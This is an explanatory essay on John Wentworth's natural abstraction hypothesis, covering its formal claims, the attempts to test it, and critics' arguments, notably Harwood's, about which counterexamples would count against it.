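# What would count as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis

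## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the physical world can be summarized well in only a limited number of ways, and very different minds, human and artificial, will come to use the same summaries as concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), developed the hypothesis in a series of online essays from about 2020. If he is right, the concept "tree" comes more from forests themselves than from human convention, and a machine that learned enough about forests would arrive at it too.

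An abstraction, in this debate, is a summary of a system that discards most of its detail and keeps what some range of predictions requires. Wentworth's standard example, from his essay *Anatomy of a Gear*, is a gear turning in a gearbox. Each atom in the gear has a velocity in three dimensions, so a full description of how n atoms are moving takes 3n numbers. Suppose someone measures every atom in one small patch of the metal. Neighbouring atoms vibrate together, but the correlation fades over a short distance, so the measurements reveal almost nothing about individual atoms on the far side of the gear except what follows from the gear's rotation speed, which can be calculated from the patch's average motion and its distance from the axle. That speed predicts the average motion in every other patch and in the neighbouring gears, so predicting what happens elsewhere in the gearbox takes one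 number instead of 3n.

The rotation speed is also an example of redundant information, meaning information about a system that an observer can recover from many separate parts of it. An observer can work out the rotation speed from any patch, but no distant patch holds a readable trace of one particular atom's thermal motion.

A summary of this kind does not answer every question. Wentworth gives the example of the sound an object makes when struck, which depends on the vibrations of all its little parts. On his account, the gear is a good unit of description because we can answer a very broad range of questions without those details.

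### The statement of 2021

Wentworth gave the hypothesis its best-known form in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), where he split it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
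- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

"Far away" covers more than distance in space. Two parts of a system are far apart when any influence between them has to pass through many layers, and noise in those layers wipes out most of the signal. A cognitive system is anything that models its surroundings to predict or act, such as a person, an animal or a trained neural network. Convergence means that different cognitive systems end up with the same abstractions.

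The three claims can fail separately. The world might abstract well even if human concepts don't match its good summaries. Or people might use those summaries for reasons peculiar to human brains, so machines might not use them. Wentworth considered abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims, and convergence a more mathematical one. He hoped to prove theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, using experiments to show which theorems were worth proving.

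Limited capacity is supposed to connect the structure of the world to the contents of a mind. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth pointed out that a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest could predict everything about the forest without using the concept of a tree, because it carries all the detail and needs no summaries. Real predictors cannot carry that much detail, so they keep the information that bears on distant things and drop the rest. The hypothesis therefore concerns systems with bounded resources, which in practice includes every system anyone is likely to meet.

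It is less clear how many kinds of system the hypothesis covers. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan (2022) asked Wentworth what counted as "a lot" of agents and which class of agents he had in mind. Wentworth replied that his mathematics did not yet address the question. He had begun to think of agents as things that steer events at a distance. Such an agent would have to care about the information that travels, because it can act through no other channel. This is a reason to expect convergence among agents of that type, but it does not settle which systems belong to the type.

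Wentworth also softened the wording in that interview. In 2021 the claim was that the low-dimensional summaries were "exactly" the concepts that people typically use. A year later he said they were basically the human ones "for the most part", and that some human concepts could fail to match the natural boundaries some of the time without undermining the hypothesis.

### A finer division

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, after discussing it with him, and found that the usual three-part statement ran several claims together. They proposed a longer list, and its labels are useful for keeping the later arguments apart:

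- Claim 0: the universe abstracts well. Summaries exist that are vastly smaller than the things they describe and still work, even if nearly all of them break down somewhere.
- Claim 1a: most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions.
- Claim 1b: the abstractions that most cognitive systems use form a roughly discrete set.
- Claim 1c: most general cognitive systems can learn all of these abstractions.
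- Claim 1d: humans and machine-learning models both use them.
- Claim 2: natural abstractions are functions of redundant information.

Some version of claim 0 is uncontroversial, since science and ordinary life would be impossible without it. Claim 1a is the stronger claim that all systems draw on the same small pool of information about an object such as a gear, and that this pool excludes most of what is true of the object. One system may track the gear's speed while another tracks its mass or temperature, but if the claim is right, no system tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom.

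Claim 1b, discreteness, is needed because systems that draw on the same pool of abstractions could still use different concepts. Let ω be the gear's rotation speed and T its temperature. A system could track both, or it could track a single mixed quantity, ω^α · T^β, for some numbers α and β. Varying α and β gradually gives an endless family of slightly different abstractions, all from the same pool. Discreteness is the claim that real cognitive systems use ω and T themselves rather than the mixtures. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow for some blurring, because systems with different goals and surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of a concept. But the blurring has to be small enough that natural abstractions stay distinct from one another. If it were large, two systems could hold concepts that were nearly but never quite the same, and there would be much less point in calling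 them "the same abstraction".

Claims 1a and 1b together still allow a machine whose concepts hardly overlap with ours, because it might have learned a different subset of the abstractions. Claim 1c rules this out for general-purpose systems. The reviewers' example is snow. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn one after very few encounters. The same should hold for an advanced AI system that encounters a human concept, and for people who encounter one of the system's concepts, unless that concept is too large for a human brain to hold. Because the claim is about what a system *can* learn, a missing concept doesn't count against the claim as long as the system would acquire the concept when it became relevant.

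Under claim 1d, people and current machine-learning models are among the systems that converge. The claim allows for natural abstractions that nobody has yet had reason to form, so it is weaker than the 2021 wording of human-compatibility and easier to defend.

Claims 1a to 1d concern what minds do, while claim 2 proposes a way to describe natural abstractions mathematically, as functions of redundant information. Claim 2 also holds in only one direction, since not every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction. For example, the mixture of speed and temperature is such a function, because both can be read off any patch of the gear, but by claim 1b it is not a natural abstraction. The proposal would also be uninformative if nearly all information were redundant, so it comes with the further claim that most information is not, because most physical interactions are local,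 and noise and chaos destroy most of the information those interactions pass along.

Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines redundancy with a procedure. The procedure starts with measurements of many patches of the gear, deletes one at random, and draws a replacement from the probability distribution for that patch given all the others. It then repeats this many times. Each replacement has the right average rotation, because the remaining patches determine it, but its atoms move in a new random pattern. In the long run, only the rotation speed is left of the original state, and the information that survives in this way is the redundant information. Its amount is the mutual information between the original values and the values after indefinitely many rounds, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

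Taken strictly, this definition counts very little information as redundant. Wentworth's smallest example is a coin flip and a written record of the result. If the record is always right, the result survives forever, because each item can be restored from the other. If the record is wrong one time in ten, replacing both items carries roughly a one-in-five chance of losing the original result, and almost nothing of it remains after a hundred rounds. Real summaries are seldom perfect copies, but many imperfect copies together can preserve information for a long time. Suppose n separate measurements of a stick's length each have a typical error of σ. Over T rounds of replacement, their average drifts by about σ√(T/n), which is negligible as long as n is much larger than T. For practical purposes, then, redundant information is information that decays slowly because very many parts of the world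 carry it.

Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident in this formal version of redundancy than in most of the other claims. A flaw in the mathematics would count against claim 2 but not against claims 1a to 1d, since minds might converge on abstractions that nobody had yet managed to define. Conversely, the world could contain exactly the redundant information that Wentworth describes, and some capable machine could still organise its thinking around something else.

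### What hangs on it for AI alignment

People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the states of the quantum fields that make them up. To do what people want, an AI system must therefore have some representation of the things they care about. But as Wentworth told Filan, the variables in a system's model of the world need not correspond to anything in particular in the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis would give us reason to expect that some of them do, and that they correspond to the same things as the variables in our own models.

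If the hypothesis is true, researchers could expect to find human concepts inside a neural network in a recognisable form. This would help with interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network has learned by examining its internal activity. It would also help with control. *Convergence of abstractions*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, describes the hope of finding an accurate representation of human values within a trained system and building a relatively simple mechanism around it that takes the representation as its goal. Dovetail says this is far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave about a 10% chance that AI systems would turn out aligned in roughly this way without a further breakthrough.

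Wentworth's disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how much the hypothesis can affect views on AI risk. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in terms fundamentally alien to people, at least where it matters. Wentworth reports that when he makes that one change to his own views and works through the consequences, he more or less agrees with Yudkowsky.

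Yudkowsky's reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gave a more graded view than the post's guess at his position. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects less overlap with human concepts when the concepts concern actions and what the system can do with things, and much less when they involve the system's own workings. He suggested that a machine might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not in the environment and the machine may have nothing like effort. So a sceptic can accept convergence on the concepts of physics and still deny it for many of the concepts that alignment needs.

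The claim that an AI system will learn human values the way it learns the concept "tree" goes beyond the hypothesis, though Wentworth's 2020 essay encouraged that reading. He observed that some neural networks trained only to predict contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees, and he argued that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of such systems would represent human values in a similarly simple form.

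He has since said that the essay didn't separate two claims well. He endorses the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He says he is agnostic about whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and he names the wide differences in values between cultures as the main kind of argument that they are not. The essay had attached its 70% figure to values, but he later described it as a figure for the weaker claim about inputs together with the hypothesis itself, and raised it to at least 85%.

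The discussion below focuses on the weaker claim, because different evidence bears on the two claims. People who disagree about whether to cut down a forest have different values but the same concept of a tree. Their disagreement is evidence against the idea that human values are a natural abstraction, but not against the idea that trees are one.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes the hypothesis as "mainly an empirical claim", and Wentworth wrote it to introduce a project for building the tools that a test would need. One reader who reviewed the essay liked the project but asked what would count as success or failure in such a test. That is hard to answer because the three claims concern "most" physical systems, a "wide variety" of architectures and "approximately" the same summaries. If a capable AI system lacked a concept that every human adult has, and could not be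 taught it, it would be unclear whether this counted against the hypothesis or only showed that the system or the concept was an exception.

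## The proponents' case and their plan for testing it

Wentworth's reasons for believing the hypothesis come mostly from physics. One of his standard examples is a gas in a sealed box. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so a tiny error in the starting measurements soon makes an observer's knowledge of individual molecules useless. Collisions cannot change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, so an observer's knowledge of those quantities stays accurate. After a short time, they are all an observer can use to predict how the molecules are moving. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research programme, Wentworth stresses that this is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas.

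Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on the same idea independently. He explains its appeal by asking how well anyone could predict the velocity of one molecule in a box of gas much later. Someone learning physics gets better at this until they reach the standard statistical formula for a gas of that energy. After that, more intelligence doesn't help unless they can exactly simulate every molecule in the box.

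Noise, like chaos, can keep small details from having a traceable effect far away. The jostling of molecules inside a resistor has no traceable effect on a distant part of the circuit, where only the relation between the resistor's voltage and current matters. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that the success of science shows how common such cases are. Billions of things, including the phase of the moon, could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a hill. In practice, an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

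### Why minds should converge

None of this yet shows that minds will use the same concepts. In the discussion below *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, Wentworth argues that they will because reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions. A mind can reason without abstractions, for example by simulating a forest molecule by molecule. Its answers will be correct, but it may need exponentially more computation, enormous amounts of data, or both. A mind can also save effort by using an abstraction that does not fit the world, but then its predictions fail and its actions suffer.

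Tracking every molecule of the gas would give correct predictions but take far too much computation. A theory that pressure depends on the colour of the box would be easy to compute, but it would be wrong. Energy, particle number and volume give good predictions with very little computation. Wentworth allows that two systems may use different natural abstractions, or be wrong about different things. But he expects practically all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions, because the alternatives take too much computation.

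The argument shows that a capable mind must use *some* accurate summary that takes little computation to use. To conclude that minds will converge, it also needs the premise that there are few such summaries. One reader of the 2021 essay distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis" and thought the sled example supported only the useful one. This reader took the existence of competing schools in science as evidence against uniqueness.

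Wentworth defends the stronger claim with an analogy to clustering algorithms, which sort data points into groups. Suppose the points on a graph form six tight clumps. Different algorithms will draw the boundaries slightly differently, and a crude one may find two or three groups instead of six. But they will not produce a continuous range of groupings between one big group and six separate ones. This is a fair description of clumped data. The analogy holds only if the things we have concepts for are clumped in the same way, which the critics doubt.

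Wentworth also argues from language. People can work out what someone means by a word from very few examples, and he says this would be impossible if a word could mean just anything. If things differed in only 30 yes-or-no respects, there would be about a billion kinds of thing, and 2 to the power of a billion sets of them that a word could cover. One example, labelled yes or no, can at best halve the number of candidate meanings, so finding the right one would take about a billion examples. A learner who starts with a million candidates needs only about twenty. Speaker and learner must therefore be choosing from a fairly short list, which Wentworth takes to consist of natural abstractions.

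The argument is convincing about the length of the list but much less so about its origin. Speaker and learner have nearly identical brains, which could give them the same list just as a shared world could. Learning is also sometimes slow. Another reader of the essay described how Western anthropologists struggled to understand traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by picturing a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, though it could be entirely imaginary. A proponent can reply that the hypothesis concerns what minds can learn, not how quickly, but the argument from language depends on people learning quickly.

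### The 2021 plan

Wentworth proposed one type of experiment for each part of the hypothesis. He described what to do and what to look for, but not which results would count as success or failure. The outcomes in the last two columns below follow from the wording of his claims.

| Claim | Experiment | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Simulate a realistic system in low-level detail and measure the information that reaches distant parts | A few numbers carry nearly all of it | The count of numbers grows roughly in step with the size of the system |
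| Human-compatibility | Run the same kind of simulation and inspect the summaries that come out | They correspond to things people recognise, such as solid objects | They predict well but correspond to no human concept |
| Convergence | Train predictors or agents in a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter knows, then look for those abstractions inside them | Systems of very different designs all contain them | Some systems perform well without them |

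Most real results would fall somewhere between these extremes, and the plan has no rule for interpreting them. Suppose the summary of a chair took a million numbers. That is far fewer than the number of atoms in a chair, so abstractability would pass, but no person thinks about a chair using a million numbers. For human-compatibility, somebody has to decide whether a summary is "human-recognizable", and a researcher who knows which objects are in the simulation is likely to be generous. If a trained network seemed to lack an abstraction, the experimenter could blame too little training or a search method that had missed it. Wentworth listed the search method as an unsolved problem and asked only that it be general enough to be useful. The reader who complained that the essay gave no criteria for success or failure was therefore being reasonable.

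The project was supposed to end with an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that could be placed in any of a broad class of environments, find all the abstractions that can be learned there, and present them in a standard format. Wentworth called it the project's holy grail. The ultimate test would be to point it at the real world and see whether it produced the objects and concepts that people recognise.

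If it did, that would be impressive evidence, because nobody would have built the concepts of trees or cars into the thermometer. Unrecognisable output would be harder to interpret. It might mean that human concepts are not the world's natural summaries, or that Wentworth had built the tool on the wrong definition of an abstraction. The thermometer also would not test convergence by itself, since it compares the world only with human concepts and not with those of other minds.

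### How far the plan got

He gave himself six months, funded by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and spent them working on the tools. The difficulty was computational. Stating exactly how some patches of wood in a chair depend on patches elsewhere in it requires an entry for every combination of states, which comes to 10^100 entries for a hundred patches with ten possible states each. Calculating the dependence exactly is also #P-hard in general, which puts it among problems thought to be even harder than NP-complete ones.

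Wentworth therefore began with an approximation. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), he used linear systems with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, where the calculations are all standard matrix operations. He took a randomly wired network and compared two distant regions of 110 nodes each. Three to ten numbers, depending on how one counts, captured the relation between them. When he brought in another region, two of three dimensions stayed the same.

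This result supported abstractability in a system chosen because the calculation was easy. It could not provide evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

The next step was to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear. Wentworth reported in September 2021, in the update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that this had failed. A chaotic system keeps returning close to earlier states without repeating one exactly. The paths that bring it back run far outside any small region, so nobody can tell from the region alone whether the system is chaotic, let alone which information the chaos will destroy. Wentworth had counted on a fast exchange between experiments and theory, but wrote that he was back to "glacially slow theorizing".

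Wentworth's theorizing produced what he called his most exciting result of the six months, the Telephone Theorem, named after the party game in which a whispered message changes as it passes down a line. The mutual information between a system and each layer separating it from distant things can only fall or stay level as one moves outwards, so it must approach a limit. Wentworth showed that any information that survives in the limit is carried by quantities that are exactly equal in different parts of the world, so that f(X) = g(Y) for some function f of one part X and some function g of another part Y. In the gas, energy is such a quantity. Finding these functions means solving equations, which is much easier than summing over every possible configuration of the noise in between.

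Wentworth ended the update by saying he felt very close to the first big milestone, a program that would take a low-level simulation of a system and return its natural abstractions. Both the abstractability and the human-compatibility experiments depended on such a program.

### Theory first or experiments first

Eighteen months later, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that there had still been no major empirical test, although testing was the original reason for developing the theory. They accepted that some experiments need theory first. But other researchers were already making progress in studying whether different trained networks learn the same features, while it was unclear whether Wentworth's project had come any closer to a major test in two years. They suggested some experiments he could run immediately.

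Wentworth liked the suggestions and said he had run similar tests the summer before, simple checks on small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. He did not accept that bigger tests were overdue. He said he had a good deal of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form he could show to others. For the details he was still working out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment would measure the right thing. He ran experiments when they helped him find the right answers, and he thought academic habits pushed researchers towards results that are easy to defend rather than ones that teach them something.

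He gave his estimate of about 70% in 2020, before he wrote the plan, so his confidence did not come from the experiments in it.

His position has some merit, because an experiment that uses a bad definition of abstraction can fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. But the same reasoning can postpone a test indefinitely, unless the theory is improving in ways that outsiders can check. Chan, Lang and Jenner also found gaps in the theory, and Wentworth conceded several of them. One that matters a great deal for abstractability is his assumption that if information survives over long distances only in exactly conserved quantities, there will be few such quantities. He had based this on intuition from physics and now thought it arguably false in general, so the Telephone Theorem does not by itself show that the world has low-dimensional summaries.

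Soares raised a related problem in a critical review the same year. He had tried to apply a later theorem of Wentworth's, on redundant information, to ordinary objects such as windows, and found a counterexample. Wentworth replied that the theorem did not cover it, because the theorem required infinitely many variables that never simply repeat. Soares then constructed an infinite case in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite cases. So even a very large finite system might look nothing like the infinite one the theorem describes, and real objects such as windows are finite in number. Soares remarked that physicists often use equations that work for finite systems and break down at infinity, whereas this theorem had the opposite problem.

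Soares thought somebody could probably repair the theorem, and he remained enthusiastic about the general direction. He objected to Wentworth presenting the mathematics as support for claims about everyday concepts, because he thought it was at most suggestive, and mainly to people who already shared Wentworth's intuitions. Wentworth accepted that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be.

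The two also disagree about what a repaired theory would find. Energy in a gas is an unusually clean case, and Soares suspects that a definition loose enough to include windows will also include a great many other things. Which of them a mind pays attention to would then depend on its architecture, training and goals. If so, abstractability could pass every test in the 2021 plan even if convergence failed.

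### Testing since 2023

At the end of 2023 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had a new formalism, natural latents, which Wentworth says basically solved the problem of approximation. They went straight on to a practical trial. They planned to build an image editor on top of a standard image-generating network by finding natural latents inside the network and letting users change them. If these latents matched human concepts better than the variables in earlier editors did, users would feel that they were directly changing things in the picture. This came closer to a test of human-compatibility than anything in the earlier record, and it used a network that other people had trained.

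After three or four months the project was not working very well, and Wentworth and Lorell later called it a pretty major mistake. They did not take the result as evidence against the hypothesis. They had deliberately tried the quickest and crudest method at every step and had expected it to fail, so they admit they learned little from its failure. Several weeks spent applying natural latents to fluid mechanics had also produced nothing notable by the end of 2024. The ideal outcome was a simulator that automatically chooses which summaries of a fluid to track, which now requires human judgement.

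The image editor also shows how much the verdict depends on the standard for success. In 2022 Wentworth reported that calculating natural abstractions in an image-generating network "worked quite well". Two years later, he explained that this had been a small network trained on handwritten digits, and that the image editor had worked about as well, but the two of them had set a much higher bar for it. For the digits, it was enough if something in the image moved in a natural way, while the editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head. It is reasonable to expect more from a product, but because no standard was fixed in advance, about the same level of performance counted as a success in one case and a failure in the other.

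The 2025 update of *The Plan* again puts theory first. Wentworth argues that engineering by trial and error works well mainly in fields where a solid theory has already narrowed down what to try. He and Lorell get their feedback by checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems. They regard natural latents as a first step and are looking for the next one, since the formalism describes which information a summary must contain but provides much less detail about how a mind would represent it. According to the overview *Natural abstractions*, the whole agenda employs the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

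One reader of the update thought Wentworth and Lorell were generalising too fast from a few examples. This reader had tried to classify human concepts and concluded that researchers should study particular words in great detail, then similar words, and only gradually build up to a theory.

The update describes an experiment much like the 2021 convergence test. Researchers would train a neural network on images or video of real physical systems, work out how it represents them, repeat this with other architectures and datasets, and look for what the networks have in common. The 2021 test was to use a simulation with known abstractions, so that a network could clearly fail to learn them. Nobody knows the correct abstractions for real images, and Wentworth and Lorell want to use the networks to discover them. They do not say how much disagreement between networks would count against convergence.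 Wentworth has named findings that would refute the hypothesis, but only elsewhere, in reply to someone who suspected that its defenders would not accept the critic's counterexamples.

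## The critics' charge that no counterexample is allowed to count

The critic, Alfred Harwood, published *Abstractions are not Natural* in November 2024. He had been arguing about the hypothesis with Alex Altair and other members of a fellowship in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they work), and felt he had not explained himself well. Harwood thinks the hypothesis is false. In his view, two systems end up with the same abstractions almost entirely because the systems are alike, and hardly at all because the world is suited to being summarised that way.

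Harwood starts by asking when a defender of the hypothesis would accept that two cognitive systems with different abstractions refute it. He works through four ways in which the systems could differ, and each time he expects the defender to blame that difference for the mismatch in abstractions.

### Senses, surroundings and limits

Suppose two systems have the same goals and explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. Only the first forms a concept of blue. The difference comes from the cameras, so nobody would conclude that blue is an unnatural abstraction. Harwood suspects that, for any abstraction, one could choose sensors that would make a system fail to form it. His extreme case is a person whose only sense is smell.

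One reader answered that deaf-blind people do use the same concepts as everyone else, and gave the example of Helen Keller, who learned to speak without hearing. Her case shows that a mind can learn ordinary concepts from very limited sensory input. But Keller had a sense of touch, a human brain and human teachers, so Harwood could reply that she was very similar to the people whose concepts she learned.

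The people of North Sentinel Island have almost no contact with the outside world, so they presumably have no concept of a laptop computer. Their surroundings explain the missing concept, so it isn't evidence against the hypothesis. But according to Harwood, if one of the islanders moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop for ten hours a day and still had no such concept, then at least "laptop computer" would not be a natural abstraction.

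The systems may also work under different limits. Harwood imagines a tarantula that attends lectures on Bulgarian history and is then elected president of Bulgaria. It would still have no concept of Bulgaria, because its brain is far too simple to form one. He also describes a small game to show that limits matter even when two systems perform equally well.

### The pixel game

The game uses a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board and controls a cursor. At each step it can move the cursor one pixel up, down, left or right, or flip the colour of the pixel underneath. After a million steps it scores one point for every black pixel in the top half and one for every white pixel in the bottom half, so a perfect score is 36. The game then restarts with a random board. A million steps is more than enough, since visiting every pixel takes 35 moves and no board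 needs more than 36 flips.

Harwood writes out two programs that play perfectly. One is a lookup table, a list of what to do in each case. If the cursor is on the first pixel and that pixel is white, flip it and move on; if it is black, just move on. The list continues in this way through all 36 pixels, which makes 72 rules. The other program has four:

- In the top half, if the pixel is white, flip it and move on.
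- In the top half, if the pixel is black, move on.
- In the bottom half, if the pixel is black, flip it and move on.
- In the bottom half, if the pixel is white, move on.

The short program also has to define the two halves, but that takes only a line. The program uses an abstraction, because it ignores a pixel's exact coordinates and keeps only which half the pixel is in. The lookup table uses no abstraction. If two systems learned the game, and the training penalised long programs in only one of them, Harwood would expect that system to learn the short program and the other to learn something like the table. Their abstractions would differ although their scores were identical. He thinks a defender would attribute this to the difference in training.

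The defender would have a good case, because a lookup table is an option only for tiny tasks. On a board of a million pixels, the first program would need two million rules, while the second would still need four. Harwood makes much the same point elsewhere, when discussing how to tell tables from programs that really compute something. A table gives correct answers only for the inputs it contains. People and language models face far more possible inputs than they could store, so a table must give wrong answers for some of those inputs.

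Differences in goals are harder to explain away. Mice presumably have an abstraction for the vibrations of an approaching cat, and honeybees have one for the dance that signals distant flowers. People do not form these by default because they have no use for them. Harwood expects the defender to reply that people can easily learn what the bees' dance means, and that this even supports the hypothesis because bees are so different from people. He answers that people learned it only because some of them valued understanding bees, and even they needed years of study. If the claim is that one system will share another's abstractions when it sets out to study them, he would like people to stop saying that minds *naturally* converge.

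Bees differ from people in many ways besides their goals, so Harwood returns to the game and changes only the scoring rule. System A plays as before. System B scores a point for every white pixel on the outer rim of the board and every black pixel in the 4-by-4 square in the middle. Both see the same board and have to keep their programs short. Harwood expects A to form the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle square", with neither system having any use for the other's abstractions.

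He has not trained the two systems, but his prediction is hard to doubt because the two ways of dividing the board are unrelated. Each half has 18 pixels, 8 of them in the middle square, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives B no information about what colour it should be. If B plays perfectly, the finished board scores 18 out of 36 under A's rule, which is the expected score for a board coloured at random.

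With all four conditions added, the hypothesis is that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same abstractions if they have similar senses, similar surroundings, similar constraints and selection pressures, and similar goals. Harwood thinks this stretches the phrase "wide variety". It also comes close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that systems will converge on the same abstractions if they are identical in every respect.

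### Four ways to repair the hypothesis

Accepting the four conditions is the first of four repairs Harwood offers, and clearly the one he likes least. The other three are meant to keep more of the original idea.

A defender could cite the words "there exist" and say that only *some* abstractions need to be natural, and that Harwood's examples happen to include none of them. Harwood then asks which ones are natural. He writes that, in a combative mood, he would ask for any abstraction at all and describe a system that lacks it. Readers offered him the counting numbers, "underwater", "bigger", "atom" and "food". His challenge is too easy to win, because a thermostat lacks all of these concepts. That isn't evidence about what capable minds have in common. The challenge would be a useful test only if it were limited to systems that are good at a wide range of things.

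Altair suggested a graded version of the hypothesis, in which small changes to a system's goals would change its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in its abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Someone could always invent a goal that required bizarre abstractions, but it would have to be contrived. Abstractions could then vary between systems, and some could still count as natural. This version would need measures of similarity between goals and between sets of abstractions. Harwood found the idea promising and knew of no work that had tried it.

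Altair's own game supports half of his suggestion. If A's rule changed so that one corner pixel in the top half had to be white, the shortest program would probably keep the two halves and add an exception for that corner, so a small change of goal leaves the abstractions nearly intact. The other half fails because B's rule is not contrived. "White rim, black middle" is about as simple as "black top, white bottom", but it requires completely different abstractions. Altair can be right about the real world only if it differs from the board in some way that prevents simple goals from requiring such different abstractions.

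Harwood's last option is to separate the claim about the world from the claim about minds. The universe might have an objectively best set of abstractions that many intelligent systems never use. General relativity may be the correct account of gravity, but an agent could fail to believe it because it has no interest in gravity, was born before the mathematics existed, or can do everything it wants with Newton's laws. He thinks much of the technical work on natural abstractions supports only the claim about the world. To support convergence too, somebody would have to show that the objective abstractions are also the most useful ones. One way would be to prove that an agent could have a goal that can't be stated in terms of those abstractions, but could pursue it no better than chance.

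### Wentworth's answer

Harwood had guessed that defenders would insist on all four conditions. Wentworth, replying in the discussion below *Abstractions are not Natural*, insisted on one, weakened another and rejected two. He called a lack of convergence among systems with different pressures, constraints or goals "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. He added that the pressures, constraints and goals, together with the environment, must reward fairly general-purpose capabilities, and that the system must actually achieve them.

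General-purpose capability here means the ability to pursue many different goals in an environment. The last column of the table applies Wentworth's answers to Harwood's examples, which Wentworth did not do himself.

| What differs | Does a failure to converge count against the hypothesis? | Harwood's example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | No. The systems must deal with mostly the same one. | The islander without a concept of laptops does not count. |
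| Senses | Yes, if the systems are capable enough. The more their senses differ, the more capability convergence takes. | The black-and-white system counts only if it is highly capable and still has no concept of colour. |
| Constraints and selection pressures | Yes, if the systems achieve general-purpose capability. | The lookup table does not count, because the game rewards one narrow skill. The tarantula is not capable enough. |
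| Goals | Yes, on the same condition. | Systems A and B do not count, because each has learned to do only one thing. |

Harwood was therefore right that a defender would not accept his examples, but wrong about the reason. The hypothesis would have little content if it applied only to systems with similar goals. Wentworth's version predicts that even systems with quite different goals will share abstractions once they are capable enough, and this could turn out to be false.

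His evidence about senses comes from human history. People cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. This shows that a capable species can form concepts of things it cannot sense, but since we have only our own case to go on, it doesn't show that a species with different senses would arrive at the same concepts.

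The capability proviso follows from Wentworth's view of generality. He thinks an agent that can do practically anything in an environment must be able to use practically all of that environment's natural abstractions, learning some of them as it needs them. A narrower or weaker agent will typically use only some of them, and weak agents with similar senses or goals will tend to use the same ones. He says the hypothesis still makes a falsifiable prediction about weak agents, which is that their abstractions should come from a discrete set rather than vary along a continuum.

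Harwood said this cleared up a lot and tried to restate the view. He said that even an agent that only wanted particular atoms in particular places would end up using the natural abstractions, because they are the only proper way to deal with the world. Wentworth agreed with nearly all of this but replaced "only" with "far cheaper", because using the abstractions takes much less computation, as described earlier.

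### What other readers would count

Harwood made his general complaint in an exchange with Jonas Hallgren, who works on coordination between multiple agents. Hallgren had argued that the important part of the theory was redundant information and proving things about how environments are distributed, rather than convergence between minds. Harwood replied that he kept running into the same pattern. When he pointed out that many systems do not seem to converge, people would agree that this was obviously true and move on to another part of the hypothesis, without treating it as evidence against the whole. Yet nearly every statement of the hypothesis he had read, including Wentworth's, says that many systems will converge. He suggested that it might help to stop using the name, and asked Hallgren what *would* be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

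Hallgren answered that researchers should compare how different AI systems represent reality, using natural latents or the related notion of a Markov blanket. A thing's Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates it from its surroundings. Once those variables are known, the thing and its surroundings carry no further information about each other. If the systems' representations did not converge, he would consider the hypothesis disproved, or at least count this as evidence against it.

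Hallgren's condition is easier to test than Wentworth's because it does not require the systems to have general-purpose capabilities. If two narrow image classifiers represented the same photographs in unrelated ways, Hallgren would count that as evidence against the hypothesis, whereas Wentworth could reply that neither system was general enough. Hallgren then partly withdrew his condition. He thinks the hypothesis is true under a restricted set of assumptions, and that the open question is how restricted they are. On that view, a negative result might only narrow the assumptions. So two people sympathetic to the hypothesis, answering the same critic under the same essay, disagreed about which evidence would count. Some of the pattern Harwood noticed probably comes from this disagreement, not from any one defender changing position.

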